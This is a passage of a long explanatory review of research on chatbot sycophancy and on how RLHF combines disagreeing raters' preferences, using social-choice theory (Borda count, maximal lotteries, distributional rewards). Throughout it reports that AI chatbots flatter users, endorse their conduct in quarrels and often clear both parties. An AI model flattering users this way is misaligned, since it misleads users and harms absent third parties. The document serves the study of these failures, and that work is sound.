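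A company could check its thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings by asking a random sample of users a month later whether they still stood by the advice and what had happened as a result, then comparing their answers with their original ratings. Sharma and colleagues suggest a similar approach within the product, with the assistant periodically checking in with the user.

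## Advice about conflicts: the person who is not in the chat

Asking users again a month later can expose advice that turned out badly for them. It is less likely to expose harm to the other person in a quarrel, who may suffer from the advice without ever seeing it. That person is a third party, meaning someone who is affected by an answer but neither took part in the conversation nor rated the answer.

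*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues) measures how often chatbots take the user's side and how this affects the user's attitude to the other person. The paper, first posted in 2025 and published in *Science* in March 2026, cites a survey in which nearly half of American adults under 30 had asked an AI for relationship advice.

### How often chatbots endorsed users' conduct

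The researchers gave three kinds of prompt to 11 language models, including GPT-4o and models from the Claude, Gemini and Llama families. They used another language model to classify whether each reply explicitly affirmed what the user had done or planned to do. The endorsement rate is the share of affirming replies among those that took an explicit position.

| Prompts | Number | Human endorsement | Average model endorsement |
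|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | about 87% |
| Reddit posts by people judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements about harmful acts, such as deception | 6,560 | – | 47% |

The 87% is an inference, reached by adding 48 percentage points to the human rate of 39%. The paper reports that the models are 48% above humans on general advice, and its chart labels this as a difference from the human rate, so the 48% seems to be in percentage points.

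The human rate for the Reddit posts is zero by design. The posts came from r/AmITheAsshole, a forum where people describe a conflict and other members vote on who was in the wrong, and the researchers chose only posts where the voters had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On the harmful acts, a typical model took an explicit position on only about 1,400 of the 6,560 statements, so the 47% doesn't mean that models endorsed nearly half of all the statements.

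In a letter to Science, quoted in Simanaitis Says' *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026), Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University argued that online comments may be a poor human baseline for real social life, because people flatter each other too. In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues agreed that the right baseline depends on the role people expect AI to play. Their findings also held with crowdworkers' judgements, but they left open how the judgements of the user's friends would compare. Strangers are the fairer comparison for the absent person, because the user's friends may also favour the user.

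### Three experiments on personal disputes

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, registering their analysis plans in advance. In the first two, 1,605 participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four Reddit disputes and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their conduct. In the third, 800 participants recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot set either to endorse their actions or to disapprove of them. The endorsing version affirmed users about as often as leading commercial systems did.

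The table shows how ratings on seven-point scales differed after a flattering reply, compared with a critical one.

| | Imagined dispute, tone of reply varied | Imagined dispute, stated source varied | Participant's own dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
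| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

After the flattering chat about a real dispute, participants were about 10% less willing to apologise, try to improve the situation or change their own behaviour. When they wrote to the other person, 50% apologised or admitted fault after flattery, compared with 75% after criticism. Participants also trusted the flattering chatbot more.

A warmer tone made no significant difference to these judgements, and neither did telling participants that a human had written the reply. Participants also rated the flattering and critical AIs as equally objective (Stanford, 2026). The flattering replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may be one reason users felt less need to make amends.

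The effects appeared in all three experiments, and random assignment makes it likely that the replies caused them. But the experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral chatbot or group without a chatbot, so they can't show whether approval made people more stubborn or criticism made them more contrite. Participants reported their intentions straight after the chat, and nobody checked whether they later apologised. In the real disputes, nobody had established who was at fault, so some participants who felt more strongly that they were right may have been correct.

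### Comparisons with a neutral chatbot and with none

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a flattering chatbot with one that offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In a study of 1,099 people, one conversation with the flattering chatbot did not make participants blame the other person in a conflict more or consider that person's perspective less.

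This is a partial failure to replicate, because blame and perspective-taking are close to what Cheng and colleagues measured but not the same. It fits the idea that criticism produced some of the original effect. However, Cheng and colleagues found that people often read neutral replies as approval, which would shrink any difference between a neutral chatbot and a flattering one.

The same team had 1,364 people use a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or none, for three weeks. Those who used the flattering chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), though they spent no less time with others. Satisfaction was an exploratory measure, so this result needs repeating.

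*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included a condition without any chat. Its 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, after stating which way they were leaning. Some decisions affected other people, such as how much of a sum of money to give away. The ordinary chatbot offered 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it. Yet chatting with it brought people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, and the effect was similar in moral and non-moral tasks. A version prompted to be more flattering weakened this effect but did not drive people significantly further apart than no chat did.

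Most of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected the opposite. The result is good evidence that a flattering chatbot can still give people useful reasons to reconsider. It doesn't show that third parties benefit. If one person gives away $7 instead of a planned $8, and another gives $3 instead of a planned $2, their choices are closer together but the recipients get the same total. The tasks also didn't begin with one person's account of a grievance.

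Evidence on what users like is also mixed. In research by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 500 people tried all three styles, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering chatbot. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-flattering version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, which already flattered them. People seem to lower their ratings for disagreement more reliably than they raise them for extra flattery, as Naveed and Fain also found. Training on these ratings could still discourage criticism that would help an absent partner.

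Warning users does not solve this. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a flattering chatbot. Some saw a banner saying that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong. The banner lowered trust but had no clear effect on how right people felt or on their willingness to repair the relationship, though the margins of error allow for a small benefit. Every participant used a flattering chatbot, so the experiment did not retest the effect of flattery itself.

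### The same quarrel from both sides

A chatbot that judged a quarrel on its merits would reach the same verdict whichever party asked. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested this in May 2026 with 1,000 disputes from the same Reddit forum. Each model judged each dispute twice, once as the original poster had told it and once as the other party might tell it. The model could say only whether the writer was in the wrong. The table shows how often each model told both parties that they were not.

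| Model | Consumer chat interface | API |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 45% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38% | 22% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21% | 11% |

Three of the four models were more lenient in the public interface than through the API, perhaps because of added instructions to be warm, though the study can't identify the cause. Most research on sycophancy uses the API and may understate how sycophantic the models are to users. Clearing both people in a conflict may sometimes be defensible, since a retelling can change the emphasis and some quarrels have no clear culprit. But a rate above 40% means that the verdict often depends on which person is asking.

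Measures of tone are harder to interpret, because a chatbot can acknowledge someone's anger without agreeing that their partner deserves it. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) rewrote human answers so that they showed the writer had listened, and almost every rewritten answer counted as validating.

Real conversations show a similar problem. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 requests for guidance from March and April 2026. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of them overall but in 25% of those about relationships. A common example was Claude agreeing outright that the other person was in the wrong, although it had only the user's account. Sycophancy was twice as common when users pushed back (18%, against 9%), which they did most often in conversations about relationships.

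Newer models may do better. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 and Opus 5 averaged 1.77 in Anthropic's sycophancy audit, where 1 is the best score and 10 the worst. The audit covers sycophancy in general, so it doesn't show how either model treats the absent party in a quarrel.

### How third parties can drop out of the reward

None of these figures shows that training on users' approval made chatbots side with them. *Don't Blame The Preferences* points to earlier stages of training. In three open models, sycophancy after supervised fine-tuning was already at least 92% of its level after preference training, on all three benchmarks. Preference training raised it in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. But these were research models with public training recipes, and the result is limited evidence of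 what would happen if a company trained on its own users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings or return visits.

The concern about third parties doesn't depend on where today's sycophancy came from. It rests on how the reward is built:

1. RLHF estimates its reward from the judgements of particular people.
2. Anyone else's interests enter the reward only if a rater cares about them, a written rule protects them or the developer adds a separate reward for them.
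3. User signals come only from the person in the conversation.
4. Training on user signals alone therefore counts other people only as far as that person does.

This describes the reward correctly, but the reward does not determine the whole policy. If a model has learned from pretraining and example answers to consider both sides of a quarrel, it will keep some of that habit, but less as the optimisation pressure β increases.

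### One quarrel and three raters

Suppose Nadia pulls out of a visit to her partner Tom's parents because of a work deadline. She has known about the deadline for a week but tells Tom only on the morning they are due to leave. They argue, and she asks a chatbot whether she was wrong. The chatbot could back her and call Tom controlling, say that staying to work was reasonable but that she should apologise for telling him so late, or back Tom and call her selfish.

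The table gives invented rewards for each answer, depending on who does the rating. The last row shows the most common answer after training at β = 1, if all three start out equally likely.

| Answer | Nadia | Neutral annotator | Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back Nadia | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Suggest an apology for the late notice | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Back Tom | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Most common after training | Back Nadia (71%) | Suggest an apology (67%) | Back Tom (71%) |

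At β = 3, about 95% of answers would be the rater's favourite, whether the rater is Nadia or Tom. Tom is no more impartial than Nadia, so letting him rate the answers instead would only reverse the bias.

Nadia's scores in the table reflect only her own comfort, but she may also care about Tom. If she gives his scores a weight of w, her reward for an answer y becomes

r(y) = r_Nadia(y) + w · r_Tom(y)

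Backing Nadia scores 1 point higher for her and 2 points lower for Tom than suggesting an apology. If she gives his interests weight w relative to her own, backing her leads by 1 − 2w. The two answers tie at w = 0.5, and the trained chatbot gives each about 45% of the time. At w = 1, when she counts his interests as much as her own, suggesting an apology is the most common answer, at 58%.

### Concern for the other person and knowledge of their side

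Many users care about the people they quarrel with. In Cheng and colleagues' research, even among letters written after flattery, half contained an apology or an admission of fault. Users also have selfish reasons to want advice that keeps a relationship going. If Tom moves out, Nadia may regret the answer she liked, and a later rating could record her regret, but it would not record harm to a stranger she never meets again.

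A chatbot can change a user's concern before the user rates the answer. In the experiments, flattery made people less willing to repair the relationship, and they then rated the flattering replies higher. Nadia might start the chat with a w of 0.6 and end it with a w of 0.4. She would then give a higher rating to the answer that backs her, although her original priorities favoured an apology.

Annotators have no stake in the quarrel, and strangers can be willing to side against the person telling the story, as the Reddit votes show. Raters in *ELEPHANT*'s advice data likewise showed no preference for the user's framing. But impartial annotators still lack the facts a user leaves out. If Nadia doesn't mention that she had known about the deadline for a week, a fair annotator may choose the answer that backs her, and Tom isn't there to correct her account.

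Guidelines can also narrow whose interests an annotator considers. The guidelines for producing InstructGPT's training data put helpfulness to the user above harmlessness. An annotator who followed that rule strictly might prefer an answer that helped Nadia write a cutting message to Tom.

### Rules that protect people outside the conversation

A company can use safeguards that don't depend on raters' goodwill. Meta AI had a separate safety reward alongside its reward for hearts, and written rules can forbid a chatbot from helping with violence or fraud. Ordinary unkindness and small deceptions are harder to cover. Cheng and colleagues asked models about conduct such as making someone wait out of spite and pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

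Anthropic tried a more specific remedy for relationship advice. It wrote artificial scenarios based on the ways users pressed Claude to agree, had Claude write two replies to each, and had another copy of Claude grade the replies against the company's written constitution. Anthropic then tested new models by having them continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. On relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. The two models also differed in many other ways, and Anthropic does not claim that this training caused the improvement.

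In the example, a rule that took 2 points off any answer blaming Tom based only on Nadia's account would cut the share of answers that back her from 71% to 24%. The share suggesting an apology would rise to 67%, the same as with the neutral annotator. Nadia's ratings could then stay in the reward without deciding the outcome. But the company would decide what Tom is owed, and he would have no more say than before.

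### People who never use a chatbot

Tom may never have used a chatbot. Users who dislike a model can give it a thumbs down, switch to a competitor, or complain publicly, as ChatGPT's users did in April 2025. Someone who only lives with a user has none of these options. A/B tests miss such people too, because the tests compare how users behave.

ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to Conlon and Schwardmann, and several competitors had hundreds of millions each. Even if nobody used more than one of these chatbots, most of the world's population would be absent from the feedback signals. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's users are not a representative sample of the population.

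Chatbots may affect non-users even when there is no quarrel, since a friend who uses one might confide in them less. In another of Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues' experiments, 592 people discussed a personal problem with a flattering or neutral chatbot and then thought about raising it with a friend, relative or partner. Those who used the flattering version expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand them, and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough.

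Only chatbot users were questioned in these experiments, so the evidence about third parties is indirect. A more direct test would recruit couples or pairs of friends, randomly assign one member of each pair a flattering or a balanced chatbot, and ask the other member a few weeks later how the pair's disagreements had gone.

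## How a reward model combines people who disagree

Tom has no influence on the chatbot Nadia uses because he rates nothing. People who do rate answers can lose out too, because RLHF combines their judgements into one score per answer. When developers fit that score, they also choose a rule for settling disagreements, usually without meaning to.

### The Borda theorem

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved which rule it is. If people have different preferences and a developer fits a single Bradley-Terry reward to all their choices, the reward ranks answers by Borda count:

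Borda(a) = the average, over all answers b, of P(a preferred to b)

Here P is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers a to b. The theorem is that r(a) is greater than r(b) exactly when Borda(a) is greater than Borda(b). This holds if every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared, the data are unlimited, and the reward model can give any answer any score.

The reason lies in how the fitting works. At the lowest possible loss, the model's predictions add up correctly for each answer a:

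Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ P(a preferred to b), summing over all other answers b

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for answer a, and the right side is the number a actually gets. An answer with a higher reward has more predicted wins. Since the two sides are equal, the answer with more actual wins must have the higher reward.

The theorem applies not only to differences between people but to any "hidden context", Siththaranjan and colleagues' term for anything that affects a choice but that the reward model can't see, such as who the annotator was or which instructions they followed. If the hidden context acts like random noise that is the same for every answer, the reward model still ranks answers by their average benefit. The ranking can depart from that order when people differ systematically about particular answers.

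### Five people and three colours

In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025), five people rank three colours. Two put red first, then green, then blue, while the other three put blue first, then red, then green. If everyone compares every pair, red wins 7 comparisons, blue wins 6 and green wins 2. Red therefore comes first overall, although three of the five people rank blue first.

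Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to these choices gives scores of about 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green. The table compares the model's predictions with what people chose.

| Comparison | Real share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| Red over blue | 40% | 58% |
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |

The model gives each colour a single score, which can't reproduce all three shares. It gets every share wrong but still predicts the right total of wins for each colour. Red should win 1.4 of its two comparisons on average (0.4 against blue and 1.0 against green), and the model also predicts 1.4 (0.58 and 0.82), because it overestimates red against blue by as much as it underestimates red against green.

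Training then increases the error. If the three colours start out equally likely, a policy tuned on these scores answers red 71% of the time and blue 28% at β = 3, and red 95% of the time at β = 10.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tried this with Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, using 2,048 simulated comparisons from the same population. After ordinary RLHF, the model answered red almost every time. When they removed green from the options and trained again, it answered blue, even though the population's preferences between red and blue had not changed.

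### Twenty students in a hundred

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a government grant for students from low-income families. Poorer students need to know about it to see how they could afford college.

Suppose 80 students in 100 prefer an answer that leaves out the grant and 20 prefer one that includes it. The fitted reward gap is log(80/20), or about 1.39. At β = 3, a chatbot that started out giving the two answers equally often would leave out the grant about 98% of the time. Suppose also that leaving it out gives each of the 80 students 1 point of benefit and costs each of the 20 students 50 points. The average student is then 9.2 points worse off, but the comparisons would be the same if the 20 had lost only 1 point each.

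Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank answers by average benefit from comparisons alone, however many comparisons it has. Their proof uses an example in which answer A is worth 0 to everyone, and B is worth 3 to half the users and −1 to the rest, so B is better on average. If B were instead worth 1 to half the users and −3 to the rest, A would be better. People who always choose the answer worth more to them split 50/50 in both cases, so the comparison data is the same.

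The outcome also depends on which other answers the developer asks people to compare. If the developer adds four answers to the college example that discuss only the grant, the 80 students rank these last, and the 20 rank them below the full answer with the grant but above the answer without it. The answer without the grant still wins 80% of its comparisons, but the full answer now wins 84%, because all 100 students prefer it to each of the four new answers. The full answer therefore moves into first place, although students still split 80 to 20 on the original two answers. A related weakness is what voting theorists call a clone effect, in which adding near-copies of a candidate changes the winner.

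The fitted scores also depend on how often people compare each pair. If the five people in the colour example compared red with blue more than twice as often as each of the other pairs, blue would have the highest score. A developer usually draws the answers people compare from its own model, so the kinds of answers that model tends to produce influence the result before anyone states a preference.

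People who submit more comparisons also get more votes, so the reward matches a Borda count of people only if everyone is equally likely to supply a comparison. If the five people chose only between red and blue, and one red supporter submitted three times as many choices as each of the others, red would win 4 comparisons out of 7. This concern is realistic because about 20 people produced some 80% of Anthropic's early data.

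Raters can also exploit the rule. If two of the three blue supporters falsely claimed to prefer green to red, red would drop to 5 wins, green would rise to 4 and blue would come first with 6.

### Unanimous preferences

One virtue of Borda count is that if everybody prefers one answer to another, it ranks the preferred answer higher, a property economists call Pareto optimality. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, show that a reward model can lose even this guarantee when there are limits on which scores it can give to which answers.

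Linear reward models score an answer by adding up its measured features with fixed weights. For these models, the Bradley-Terry loss and a broad family of other convex losses provably fail two tests. Pareto optimality requires the model to rank one answer above another if everyone prefers it. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the model can express that ranking, the model produces it. Failing a test means giving the wrong result for at least one set of answers and voters, not for every set. These failures can occur even if everyone submits a complete ranking.

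Their proof translates into a chatbot example. Suppose a reward model measures only detail and warmth, and people compare three answers:

- a brief, cool answer (detail 0, warmth 0)
- a fuller, warm one (detail 1, warmth 1)
- a very full, warm one (detail 2, warmth 1).

Sixty per cent of people like warmth a lot and detail a little, so they rank the fullest answer first and the brief one last. The other 40 per cent dislike detail, don't care about warmth and rank the answers in the opposite order.

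Raters split 60/40 on every pair of answers. The best fit therefore assigns the same change in reward to the step from brief to fuller as to the step from fuller to very full. The first step adds detail and warmth, while the second adds only detail, so the model assigns no value to warmth.

Suppose each answer now has a near-copy, and the copy of the brief answer is slightly less detailed and slightly warmer than the original. Everyone prefers this copy to the original, the majority because it is warmer and the minority because it is briefer. The reward model scores the original higher because it has learned only that detail is good.

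Ge and colleagues also designed a rule that passes both tests. It starts from Copeland's method, which ranks each answer by how many others it beats in a majority vote. It then allows only rankings that a linear model can express and that respect unanimous preferences. But the rule does not satisfy separability, roughly the principle that if two groups of voters separately produce the same ranking, combining their votes should produce it too.

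Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical and that they were not trying to outperform existing RLHF. The limits of linear models also apply less directly to a large neural network, which can learn new features as it trains. But like a linear model, a network that has to judge unseen answers can't score each one independently. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) examines what is lost when a less restricted model has to pass the two tests.

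### How much average benefit RLHF can lose

A method can fail such tests and still serve people reasonably well. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how much benefit users can lose under a method. They use its distortion, which is the highest average benefit any policy could achieve divided by the average benefit the method delivers in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that users might get only half the average benefit they could have had.

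In their model, strength of preference shows up in the data because people who barely care choose almost at random, while people who care a lot choose consistently. In the college example, if the 80 well-off students chose the shorter answer only 55% of the time and the other 20 never did, it would win just 44% of comparisons and lose to the answer with the grant.

This helps only up to a point, because a person can't choose an answer more than 100% of the time, however much is at stake. Let every answer be worth between 0 and 1 to each user, and let s measure how sharply people choose. (Gölz and colleagues call it β, but it has nothing to do with optimisation pressure.) If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

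D = (s/2) · (1 + exp(−s)) / (1 − exp(−s))

At s = 4.6, people choose an answer worth 0 over one worth 1 about 1% of the time, and D is 2.34. To see where the loss comes from, suppose an answer is worth 1 to 1% of users and 0 to the rest, while each alternative is worth about 0.0043 to the other 99% and 0 to the 1%. The answer wins exactly half its comparisons, so the data don't favour it over the alternatives, even though its average benefit is 2.34 times theirs.

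RLHF's distortion can exceed this minimum. Without a KL penalty, it is at most D², which is about 5.5 at s = 4.6. For large s, it can reach roughly s, twice the minimum. If training also has to keep the policy close to its starting point, the distortion can grow exponentially with s.

The exponential result needs a mismatch between the answers people compare and those the policy gives. Suppose most comparisons involve an answer C that the starting policy almost never produces. Training can hardly make C more common, so in practice the choice is between A and B. The reward model scores these two mainly on their results against C. A tiny minority who love B can lift B's win rate against C above A's, even if A is far better on average. The distortion has no upper limit if one answer in a pair can be selected based on the other.

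These are worst cases, not estimates for ChatGPT or Claude. Developers who draw the compared answers from the starting policy avoid the mismatch, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do in that case. Their analysis also applies to public leaderboards. Chatbot Arena fits a Bradley-Terry model to votes from people with very different tasks, so its top-ranked model may not be the one that benefits the average user most.

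### Losses without any disagreement

Comparisons can mislead even when all annotators agree. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) treats questions as "voters" and the strategies a model could use to answer them as "candidates". A model can't recognise the ideal strategy for every question, so it has to use one strategy for many questions.

Suppose strategy A is worth 1, 1 and 0 on three questions, B is worth 0, 0 and 1, and C is worth 0.9 on all three. C never comes first, but it is nearly as good as the best strategy on every question and has the highest total, 2.7 against 2 for A and 1 for B. When the strategies are compared in pairs on each question, A wins four comparisons, C wins three and B wins two, so a Borda count picks A.

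Zhao and colleagues prove that this problem goes beyond Borda count. For any pretrained model and any method that learns only from comparisons, there is a goal on which the result falls short of the best achievable by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. This holds even with unlimited, error-free comparisons, provided that the possible questions far outnumber both the strategies and the model's internal ways of telling questions apart.

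They argue that careful reasoning is a strategy like C. Rechecking a step often turns out to be unnecessary, so an annotator may prefer the direct answer, but the habit helps the model on harder questions. For each of 50 reasoning questions, they had Gemini 2.0 Pro act as the annotator and choose between two correct answers, one with backtracking and one without. It preferred the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases, including when it followed InstructGPT's labelling instructions. Human annotators might choose differently, and a developer could tell them not to penalise backtracking, but that works only if the developer already knows which habits are valuable.

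As a remedy, Zhao and colleagues suggest asking annotators to score how good some answers are, as well as choose which is better. In theory, a small number of scores can limit the loss to a constant factor. Annotators could also flag especially bad answers or say when a preference is strong. In the college example, a few students explaining that they could not afford college without the grant would provide information that thousands of comparisons leave out. But the scores would have to reflect real benefit, and people might exaggerate.

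### The case for broadly acceptable answers

*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* treats it as obvious that the final ranking should agree with majority preferences. The colour example shows why somebody might disagree. Red is everyone's first or second choice, while blue is the last choice of two people in five. If the colours were answers to a question about religion, and three people loved the blue answer but two found it insulting, many would think red was the better choice for a chatbot that has to serve all five.

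An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, note that Borda count favours consensus options. They suggest this may help explain why tuned chatbots seem to give "the safe average", which people usually attribute to safety training. The same averaging can dilute a large group's strong preferences and remove rare but important ones.

Giving more weight to strong feelings can mean catering to the people with the most extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be quite dangerous. A student who needs a grant and a fanatic who can't bear to hear an opposing view may both care intensely, and measuring intensity doesn't distinguish between them.

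Borda count doesn't reliably favour compromise either. In the college example, every student ranks the full answer first or second once the grant-only answers are available. The full answer still loses if there are one or two grant-only answers, ties if there are three and wins if there are four. Whether a compromise wins therefore depends partly on how many poor answers people happened to see.

### How RLHF differs from an election

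Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, caution against applying results from voting theory directly to chatbots. An election has a fixed list of candidates, and voting theory often assumes that every voter ranks them all. In RLHF, each annotator sees only a tiny sample of the unlimited possible answers, and the reward model is meant to score answers nobody has seen as well.

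Dai and Fleisig conclude that some of the classic tests of voting rules have no clear equivalent in RLHF. The requirement that a majority's first choice must win makes little sense if there is no single winner, and strategic voting is a smaller worry when the number of possible answers is very large. Unanimity carries over if developers apply it to new answers and new people and ignore trivially small differences. Dai and Fleisig still think voting theory is relevant, and argue that RLHF research has concentrated almost entirely on predicting judgements of new answers and neglected how to combine the judgements of people who disagree.

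Another difference is that prompts can reveal context. If a student writes that their parents can't pay for college, the reward model can learn to score the grant answer highly for such prompts. Siththaranjan and colleagues wanted to train reward models on a mixture of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, but the models could infer from the prompt which standard applied. To hide the standard, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data by the opposite one. The Borda theorem therefore matters most when people who type the same thing want different answers, as may happen when a student who doesn't know that grants exist asks the same question as a wealthier one.

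### Maximal lotteries

Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose replacing Borda count with a maximal lottery, which is a probability distribution over answers. An answer drawn from it wins, on average, at least half its comparisons with answers drawn from any other distribution. If one answer beats every other in a majority vote, the lottery always picks it. In the colour example, it picks blue whether or not green is available.

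Majorities can also form a circle, preferring red to blue, blue to green and green to red. If the majorities are the same size, the lottery picks each colour a third of the time. In the Gemma experiment, a method designed to approximate maximal lotteries did this, while ordinary RLHF chose green almost every time because of chance differences in training.

Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced the practical version, Nash learning from human feedback, in 2023. It trains a model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, rather than giving each answer a single score, then searches for a policy that no other permitted policy beats. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion never exceeds D, the lowest guarantee they show to be possible. Their proof holds however the developer picks the pairs and however close the policy must stay to its starting point.

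A maximal lottery gives up compromise. Without a KL penalty, an answer that 51% of people prefer to every alternative appears 100% of the time. If all 80 well-off students consistently choose the answer without the grant, the lottery leaves the grant out no matter how many other answers the developer adds. When majority preferences form a circle, it also gives people different answers by chance, which may be fine for a favourite colour but is less appealing for medical advice. So far, the colour experiments show only that the method works in a tiny case built to expose Borda count's weaknesses.

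### A distribution of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues keep the scores but give each answer a range of them. In one version, the reward model predicts an average μ and a spread s for each answer, and training minimises

loss = −log Φ( (μ(chosen) − μ(rejected)) / √(s(chosen)² + s(rejected)²) )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and s is now a standard deviation. A wide spread indicates that people disagree about the answer or that the standards they applied conflict. In another version, the model assigns a probability to each of ten possible scores. A developer can read the answers with wide spreads, or train cautiously by using a score near the bottom of each answer's range instead of the average.

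The researchers tested the method on the mixed helpfulness and harmlessness data, using 187 prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. For each prompt, the reward model scored one safe reply and one harmful reply. The cautious versions used the first percentile of the predicted scores.

| Reward model | Scored the harmful reply higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
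| Average and spread | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Average and spread, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten possible scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten possible scores, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distributions alone made the results slightly worse, and the improvement came from using them cautiously. Harmful replies scored well on helpfulness and badly on harmlessness, so their scores were widely spread and included low values. The experiment tested only reward models, and the disagreement was between two sets of instructions rather than two groups of people.

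A frank answer that most people value and a few detest would also have a wide spread, so cautious training could steer the chatbot towards answers nobody minds much. The spread doesn't show who disagrees or whether their objection is a good one. The method also can't recover how strongly people feel if the comparisons didn't capture it, because the impossibility proof covers any way of learning from comparisons alone.

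### The worst-off group

Other researchers sort annotators into groups with similar preferences, fit a reward model to each group and train the chatbot to make the lowest group's reward as high as possible. Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed a version called MaxMin-RLHF in 2024. For the college chatbot, this method would probably favour the answer that mentions the grant, because leaving the grant out hurts poorer students far more than including it bothers the others.

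This sacrifices average benefit. The worst-off group, however small, can block a change that would help everyone else. If one student in a thousand disliked all financial advice, the chatbot might have to withhold it from everyone.

The method also needs information that ordinary RLHF doesn't collect or use. The developer has to record which choices came from the same person and find groups that capture the disagreement that matters, which grouping by age or nationality may not do. Comparing the groups is harder still, because only the differences between Bradley-Terry scores are meaningful. The developer therefore can't tell which group is worst off from scores fitted separately to each one. They have to decide what an equally good outcome would be for each group, and they can't work that out from comparisons between answers. Training separate models for different people would avoid having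 to choose one answer for everyone, but the developer would still need to learn what each person wants.

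## Attempts to ask a wider public

A method of combining judgements can include only the people the developer asked. Some researchers have therefore collected ratings from a much wider range of people. Others have asked the public what rules a chatbot should follow, then either trained a model on those rules or used the answers to revise a company's existing rules.

### PRISM and its 1,500 raters

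For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. In the United States and the United Kingdom, they matched their samples to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere, they set quotas to get similar numbers from each region of the world. But all participants spoke English, and the sample was still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

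In late 2023 the researchers asked each participant to hold six conversations with language models: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something that divided their community. Up to four of 21 models replied to each opening message, and the participant rated each reply on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Unlike OpenAI's contractors, participants had no guidelines on what made a reply good.

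Most participants agreed that a chatbot should be factual and helpful. They disagreed widely about whether it should share their values, and their ratings averaged 54 on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 26. They also preferred different models. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall, and a small model from the French company Mistral ranked seven places higher among Africans. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because rankings based on random samples of 100 people also varied a lot.

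Kirk and colleagues then simulated small groups choosing one model for everybody. In the American sample, smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that the population as a whole liked less. Compared with representative groups of 100, groups of 100 men chose models that the population liked less, while groups of 100 white participants chose models that the average person liked slightly more but people who were not white liked less.

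Recruiting varied raters does not remove every bias found in ordinary feedback. PRISM's participants gave refusals lower scores, much as Meta AI's users rarely gave hearts to refusals. Kirk and colleagues also warn that people may prefer things that are bad for them or for others, so a representative sample of preferences is not necessarily a good target for training.

### Candidate answers that are too alike

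People can only choose between the answers they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, by researchers at Meta and elsewhere, shows how much this can hide about their preferences. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people for the study, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday requests and chose one of four answers to each. Three answers were designed to express different values, and the fourth was a Llama model's default response.

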